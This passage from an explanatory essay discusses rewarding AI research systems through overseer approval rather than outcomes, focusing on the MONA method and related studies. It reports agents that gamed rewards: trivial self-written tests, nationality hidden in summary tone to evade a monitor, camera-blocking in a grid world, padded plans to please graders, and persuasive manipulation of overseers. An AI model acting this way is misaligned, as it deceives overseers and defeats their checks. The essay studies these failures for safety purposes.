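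In exchange, the proxy's errors become something the system can earn reward from. They depend on the proxy:

| Proxy | Time until the reward | Errors the system could learn to exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Small training run | Hours to days | Changes that help only small or briefly trained models |
| Gain on the current model | Hours to weeks | Fixes for flaws that the successor won't have |
| Forecast by a language model | Minutes | Ideas that look like past successes but don't work |

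A system would learn to exploit a proxy's errors faster than it could learn to exploit a successor's score. It can learn very little from nine noisy scores a year, whereas a forecaster can grade thousands of proposals in a day. That speed helps the system learn bad research habits as well as good ones. The company can limit this by using the proxy only to choose among ideas and not to update the system that proposes them, but then the system doesn't learn from the proxy.

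The company could also keep checking the proxy against real results. Accurate values for about ten contributions would be enough to notice a drop in correlation from 0.8 to 0.3. In the earlier toy case, measuring one contribution worth 0.5 points took 16 controlled runs, so measuring ten would take 160, or about 18 years of frontier training at nine models a year. The company would therefore have to do the check on medium-sized models, which would miss any error that appears only at full size.

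## Can the reward come from a judgment of the work instead of its result?

An experienced researcher who reads a proposal for a data filter can often tell whether it is worth pursuing before anyone trains a model with it. A company could turn that judgment into an approval reward, where an overseer estimates how useful an action will be and training uses the estimate without waiting for the action's result. Rewards based on early measurements also arrive quickly, but they still depend on a result, such as the gain in a small run.

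Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a version of this idea, approval-directed agents, in 2014. In 2022 Ought, a nonprofit research lab, argued that developers should supervise an AI system's reasoning steps instead of its final results, an approach called process-based supervision. That year, Uesato and colleagues studied both feedback on steps and feedback on final answers, using math word problems. But judging each step does not by itself remove the influence of later results. If training still adds later rewards to the return of earlier steps, the system learns to take steps that look good and also lead to a high score at the end.

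*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, combines approval with a training rule that removes this influence. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Each action receives only its immediate reward, but the overseer who sets that reward considers the action's long-term consequences.

### Two objectives side by side

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that picks this action in each situation:

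π(sₜ) = argmaxₐ { r(sₜ, a) + E[ γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … ] }

Here argmaxₐ means the action a that makes the expression in braces largest. MONA drops the expected future rewards and adds the overseer's approval:

π(sₜ) = argmaxₐ { r_I(sₜ, a) + r_A(sₜ, a) }

The instantaneous reward r_I covers what the action achieves right away, such as code that runs. The approval r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improved the prospects for the rest of the task.

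Suppose a research system writes an evaluation for its own data filter, then writes the filter. The overseer gives a careful evaluation 0.5 in approval and a lax one 0.4, because the lax one looks slightly odd. The filter then scores 0.6 on the careful evaluation or 1.0 on the lax one. With γ at 1, ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first step with the sum of both rewards, which is 1.1 for a careful evaluation and 1.4 for a lax one, so the system learns to write lax evaluations. MONA credits the first step with only the approval, 0.5 or 0.4, so the system learns to write careful ones.

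Farquhar and colleagues call the lax strategy multi-step reward hacking. They define this as a policy following an undesired strategy over several steps and achieving a high return, where at least two of the steps are jointly necessary but individually insufficient for that return. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself. MONA addresses only the multi-step kind.

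### What the agent has a reason to control

Theorem 3.1 in the paper makes the difference precise. It uses a causal influence diagram, a graph with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. An agent has a control incentive on a variable if it could earn more by controlling that variable directly. In the theorem's notation, sᵢ is the situation that action aᵢ immediately produces, and T is the last step. When taking action aᵢ:

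- an ordinary agent has a control incentive on all of sᵢ, …, s_T and rᵢ, …, r_T
- a MONA agent has a control incentive on sᵢ and on the two rewards for that step, r_I and r_A, but not on sᵢ₊₁, …, s_T or rᵢ₊₁, …, r_T

The proof depends on whether a path of arrows runs from the action, through a variable, to a reward that training counts. Ordinary reinforcement learning has such a path, aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ, for every later step j. Under MONA, training counts only the two immediate rewards, and no arrow runs to them from a later situation. If the successor's score is a later reward, training therefore gives the research system no reason to influence it. The system still has a reason to influence the overseer's approval.

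An agent trained myopically can still follow long plans, because the overseer can reward the first step of one. Suppose the overseer values each action by the return they would expect if an expert took over right afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the trained agent then does at least as well as that expert in every situation, whereas an agent trained to imitate the expert would only match it. If the overseer can predict the return of the best possible policy, MONA finds that policy.

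These guarantees apply to the reward as the developers wrote it. If the reward is a test score that a leak would raise, a perfect forecast of the score makes leaking the best action even for a myopic agent, just as an ideal shaping potential would. The safety benefit depends on an overseer who judges actions by what the company wants instead of by the score they are predicted to produce.

### Three small tests

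Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Both methods had the same rewards and differed only in their use of later ones.

In the first environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, wrote ten tests for a Python problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the code was the share of Gemini's own tests that the code passed, minus a small penalty for length. The reward for writing tests counted a tenth as much as the reward for the code.

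The ordinary agent learned to write correct but trivial tests. For a problem about removing repeated elements from a list, its tests used an empty list, and its code always returned an empty list. Its measured return rose, but its code did badly on separate high-quality tests. Across ten random seeds, the MONA agent had a lower measured return but did better on those tests. The researchers had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, which they say may have affected what it learned.

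In the second environment, the same model summarized a loan application, then used only the summary to decide whether to accept the application. A monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. By construction, nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

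The ordinary agent exceeded that limit while the monitor found almost nothing, because the agent had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It praised the very low debt-to-income ratio of a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, but warned that an otherwise identical English applicant had very little disposable income. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not change. The MONA agent came close to the best score possible without nationality.

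The third environment is a small toy grid with two boxes, where the agent should push one box into a hole. Each box in the hole earns 1 point, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in both and earn 2 points. MONA learned the intended behavior when approval was based on a policy that pushes in only one box, while agents that planned further ahead learned to block the camera.

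*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results from the neural-network runs that the MONA team released. In 91.5% of cases the ordinary agent blocked the camera and scored twice, and in 7.7% it did the task as intended. The MONA agent's figures were 0.0% and 99.9%. In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues started from an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA training removed the behavior. This suggests that MONA does more than keep an agent from discovering the trick.

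The tests show that cutting the credit from later steps can prevent a hack that monitoring misses. However, the language-model tasks had only two steps, and the researchers designed all three environments so that hacking would increase the reward and be easy to see. A research project has thousands of steps, and nobody has published a test of MONA on one.

### How good the approval has to be

In the grid world, the researchers added random noise to the approval to imitate a poor overseer, and the agent did the task less reliably. Letting the agent optimize over several steps compensated for this, and even with large noise the researchers found a horizon that gave good performance without hacking. When the approval was good, a longer horizon made hacking more likely. The researchers could pick a suitable horizon because they knew how many steps the hack took, but a company would not know that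 number.

Random noise is also a mild error, because it does not favor any particular trick. Heath replaced the ideal approval with one learned from examples. One classifier estimated the chance that an episode would end in the intended behavior, another estimated the chance that it would end in hacking, and the reward was the first estimate minus the second. The best run showed no hacking but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this to too little training, 1,536 steps against about a million in the original experiments. An agent that has barely learned the task has had little chance to learn to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that the learned approval prevents it. Heath's classifiers also learned from examples in which hacking was labeled, and a company's records of past successors would not have those labels.

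### Can a judge learn from past successors?

A company may want its judge to learn from what helped earlier models. Farquhar and colleagues tested a related change in the loan task by replacing the overseer's opinion of the summary with a measured outcome. A frozen copy of an agent read the summary and made the loan decision, and the copy's reward became the approval for the summary. Training was still myopic, but hacking returned when the agent learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, because the frozen copy responded to it.

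They therefore rank ways of setting approval by how much each depends on outcomes, roughly from safest to least safe. The table applies their ranking to a data filter.

| How the overseer sets the approval | For a data filter | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help if the overseer did the rest | Would the filter fit the overseer's own plan? | Good plans that the overseer could not carry out earn nothing |
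| Predicts how useful the action is if the system continues | Is the filter likely to make the successor more useful? | Good ideas that the overseer does not understand earn little |
| Asks a stronger predictor | A research team or prediction market forecasts the effect | The predictor may foresee a trick and count it as success |
| Finishes the task and measures the result | The overseer completes the recipe and trains a trial model | The system may nudge the overseer into completing a trick |
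| Has an AI finish the task in a simulation | An AI completes the recipe in a small training run | Any trick that works in the small run earns approval |
| Waits for the real result | The successor's score | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

The usual proxy, the gain in a small training run, falls near the bottom of this table. A judge trained on past successors' scores fits best in the third row. It evaluates the current filter without data on how that filter affects a successor, so training gives the system no credit for that effect. But if an earlier filter had let test questions into the training text and raised the score by 5 points, a judge that learned to predict scores would approve similar filters within minutes. The system would then learn to let test questions through far sooner than it would from the successors' own scores.

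A company can reduce this risk by training the judge on tests with new tasks, removing contributions that failed an audit, and keeping the judge fixed. If it retrains the judge on every new successor, the tricks in one generation's contributions determine what earns approval in the next, which would gradually bring back the incentives of outcome rewards. It is safer to give past results to an overseer as evidence, because the overseer still has to see why a new idea should work.

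Farquhar, Lindner and Shah make a similar distinction in their blog post on MONA. Approval may draw on the agent's own explanation, a forecasting exercise or thousands of hours of research into the likely consequences, but it must not include step rewards that developers work out backwards from outcomes.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, built something close to a judge trained on past successors, using citations as the delayed result. They formed 720,341 pairs of papers from a set of 2.1 million, matching each pair by field and period, and trained a model to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. The most accurate version, with 30 billion parameters, was right on 82.7% of test pairs, up from 69.7% before training and slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. An answer counted as right only if the model gave it with the papers in either order. The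 model was also right on 83.1% of pairs from 2025, after the period of its training data.

They then used a smaller version of the judge as the reward for a model that proposes research ideas. The model writes a group of ideas, the judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. In a group of four, an idea that beats two of the other three gets a reward of 0.67. In a majority vote of three other language models, the trained model's ideas beat the untrained model's 81.5% of the time.

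The figure was already 73.0% with an untrained judge as the reward, so learning from citations accounts for only 8.5 points of the 31.5-point gain over an even split. The researchers acknowledge that they did not run any of the ideas, so the result shows only that language models preferred them. Fashionable topics can also attract citations without being useful, so a judge trained on citations may reward fashion too.

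### Rewarding research plans with checklists

A judge can check whether a plan meets requirements that a competent researcher would set, without predicting the plan's outcome. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model this way at Meta. A language model read published papers and extracted from each a research goal and a rubric, a list of ten things a good plan must include. The model in training saw only the goal. A frozen copy of the original model graded its plan against the rubric and seven general guidelines, such as having no overlooked flaws. The score was the share of rubric items that the plan satisfied.

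In a 225-hour study, machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the goals. They also approved 84% of the rubrics. Their preference is stronger evidence than the grader's scores because the experts were not part of the training. However, nobody carried out the plans, so the experts could judge only the plans and not their results.

The training also produced an early form of gaming, in which plans grew much longer because a longer plan is more likely to touch on every rubric item and language-model graders favor length. Goel and colleagues responded by strictly limiting plan length. A model can also earn the reward by paraphrasing the question if the question and the rubric come from the same part of a paper, as Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) showed in *PaperGym*. They wrote questions from a paper's goal and background and took the criteria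 from its method and experiments. Leakage of the criteria into the question was 3.7%, compared with 11.9% to 34.1% in existing datasets.

Rubrics drawn from published papers reflect solutions that worked for others, so a plan that solves the problem in a different way may miss items that only the published solution needs. Judges can also misjudge originality. In a pilot for *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a model judge took a citation as a sign that an idea lacked originality, and giving the judge a search tool did not fix this. The paper recommends showing judges whether someone checked a claim and against what evidence, which the final text of a proposal usually omits.

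### One research session under approval

A session on a data filter might have four steps.

| Step | What the overseer sees | What the overseer scores | What never reaches this step's update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose the filter | The goal, earlier notes, the proposal and the reasons for it | Whether the filter is likely to make the successor more useful | Whether the filter works |
| Write the code | The proposal and the code | Whether the code does what the proposal describes | Approval for later steps |
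| Set up a small test | The code and the planned settings | Whether the test is a fair one | The gain that the test measures |
| Report the result | The test's output and the draft report | Whether the report is accurate and the recommendation sensible | The successor's score |

The test has already run when the overseer judges the report, so the overseer sees the test's output. This would normally give the system an incentive to rig the test, since a large gain makes the report more impressive. Under MONA, approval of the report reinforces only the writing of the report, so the system gets no extra reward for choosing settings that produce a large gain.

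The company cuts the session into four one-step episodes, adds the approval to each episode's reward and applies the usual policy-gradient update, with the return Gₜ now equal to r_I + r_A. This solves most of the credit-assignment problem, because every step gets its own score within minutes and no contributor shares a reward with thousands of others. The incentivized episode shrinks from 90 days to one step, so training gives the system no reason to cooperate with other agents toward a distant score.

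The overseer now has to provide the reward signal that outcomes would have provided. If a company runs 1,000 sessions a day with 40 steps each, and a person needs five minutes to review each step, the company would need about 417 full-time reviewers. AI judges would have to handle most of the steps. One commenter on the blog post proposed that AI debaters argue over which of two steps is better until a human rater is convinced. A judge model would learn to imitate the rater, who would mark down any step they could not follow, even a correct one.

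The company must also choose the size of a step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately, as long as one step cannot do unacceptable damage. Scoring a whole research plan as one step is convenient, but it gives the system more room to mislead the overseer than scoring a single code change does.

### Keeping what works without training on it

The company can still use successor results to decide what stays in the recipe. In the retention step described earlier, it trains the successor and removes contributions that fail an ablation, while the author's parameters change only in response to approval.

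Some selection pressure remains. The recipe accumulates whatever raises the score, so a leak that gets past the overseer and the audits will stay. If later research systems learn from the company's code and notes, they will imitate the contributions that survived. Overseers also learn which ideas succeeded and will come to favor similar ones. This is useful if they understand why the ideas worked, but otherwise they will judge much like a model trained on scores.

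Choosing between whole research systems also restores some of the incentive. Suppose a company builds two systems, one of which would make a successor 0.2 points better than the other would, and keeps the one whose successor scores higher. With the run-to-run noise from the earlier toy case (0.5 points per model), the company would keep the better system only about 61% of the time. A few such choices exert little selection pressure, whereas the experiments by Krueger and colleagues selected frequently among many learners.

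### Good ideas that look wrong

The usual example is AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Expert players at first took it for a mistake, but it turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would be unlikely to produce such a move, because an overseer would not approve of it in advance. The equivalent in AI research is a data filter that improves the model even though it removes text every reviewer considers valuable.

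How much performance an agent loses when it is rewarded for judgments instead of results depends on how much easier it is to recognize a good idea than to have one. Daniel Filan, who interviewed the MONA researcher David Lindner for the podcast AXRP, thinks AlphaGo's move 37 is a weaker example of this loss than it seems, because commentators found the move unusual but took it seriously once they saw it. Other moves by Go programs look bad until someone plays the game forward about ten moves. Lindner compares recognizing good ideas to supervising students, who often bring him proposals that he can tell are excellent but would not have thought of himself. He expects that approval from strong researchers could train an agent to do research much better than he does.

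Filan suggested testing this directly by training a Go program with approval from an amateur-level program and measuring how far it surpasses its overseer. The MONA researchers had not run this test. For a data filter, the overseer could also approve a small test of an odd idea without approving the idea itself, then use the result when judging the next step. This recovers surprising ideas that show their value quickly, but not those that show it only in a full-sized successor.

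### Fooling the overseer in one step

Theorem 3.1 does not rule out manipulation of the approval itself. In the coding environment, the agent sometimes wrote a program that listed the expected answer for each test, which takes only one step. The length penalty removed the incentive to do this. A research system could do the equivalent by arguing persuasively for a useless filter. Letting the system explain its proposals helps the overseer understand them, but Farquhar and colleagues note that it can also make single-step hacking more likely.

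Their reply is that an agent has fewer ways to cheat in one step than in a long sequence, and developers can keep each step small. An agent that works over many steps can also reach situations so unfamiliar that an overseer can rely only on the numerical score. This argument is plausible for research, where it is probably easier to mislead someone about the result of a month's work than about one code change. It is weaker for proposals, because their value depends on distant effects that the overseer has to imagine.

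Filan, building on an argument by the researcher Richard Ngo, describes a harder case, in which the overseer foresees that a trick will raise the score but not how. For example, an overseer who can tell that a filter will raise the benchmark score, but not that it does so by letting test questions through, would reward a multi-step hack on its first step. An overseer who did not foresee the higher score would give the trick no extra approval, and one who understood the trick would reject it. Lindner thinks a person thinking a plan through is unlikely to foresee the score without seeing how the plan achieves it, but agrees that a prediction market could fail in this way. A judge trained to forecast successors' scores is at risk for the same reason.

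### Goals from other parts of training

MONA changes what training rewards, but a system's goals may come from elsewhere. Pretraining, or a consistent character that developers instill, could give a system long-range aims before its first approval reward. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah accept that such a system might reason about its situation and choose a single action that commits its later steps to its own goal. The approval reward doesn't rule this out, though it doesn't encourage it. Far-sighted approval could even favor a long-range goal if a system that cares about the distant future proposes the steps that overseers like best. Carlsmith gave a similar warning about forecasts.

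A short horizon does not guarantee safer choices even if training works perfectly. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which one option leads to rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and the other to −1, 10 and −100. An agent that counts only the next reward picks the first option, one that counts two rewards picks the second (9 against −9), and one that counts all three picks the first again (91 against −91). Similarly, a myopic agent could take the opening step of a long-range hack because that step happens to look good by itself. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for the hack.

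Most research systems will also have been trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on long coding tasks, where the reward is based on the result. If that training taught a system to game tests, approval rewards for its research would have to remove the habit. The grid-world agent did unlearn blocking the camera, but that was a toy setting where the approval was ideal and the habit was a single trick.

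### When the researchers would use it

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against training then-current systems with MONA. MONA lowers measured performance, and they thought developers could still detect and fix reward hacking, so they recommended improving monitoring first. They expected MONA to become valuable when developers can trust neither their measurements of outcomes nor their ability to check the agent's steps.

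They made an exception for safety properties where a company cannot accept even rare hidden failures. An agent that is rewarded for its final result and penalized whenever a monitor catches it can learn to evade the monitor, as the loan experiment showed. They compare this to a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. A company that trains on a monitor's score should therefore avoid passing later rewards back to earlier steps, unless it can tolerate hidden reasoning.

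The case for waiting has weakened since then. The agents in BAITBENCH often gamed their scores, although judges could still spot it. Work on the method has been slow. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah found it hard to train language models on more realistic multi-step tasks, and one of them wrote in the discussion of their post that the core team had moved on to other projects. Heath's grid-world study is a small pilot by one independent researcher.

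This advice suggests different rewards for different parts of AI research. An outcome reward carries little risk when the task is to make training code faster without changing its output, because a company can check the result within hours. When the task is to choose training data, the result arrives months later, and the choice can change what the test measures. Approval is most useful for such choices, provided that the overseer can tell a good data filter from one that only raises the score.
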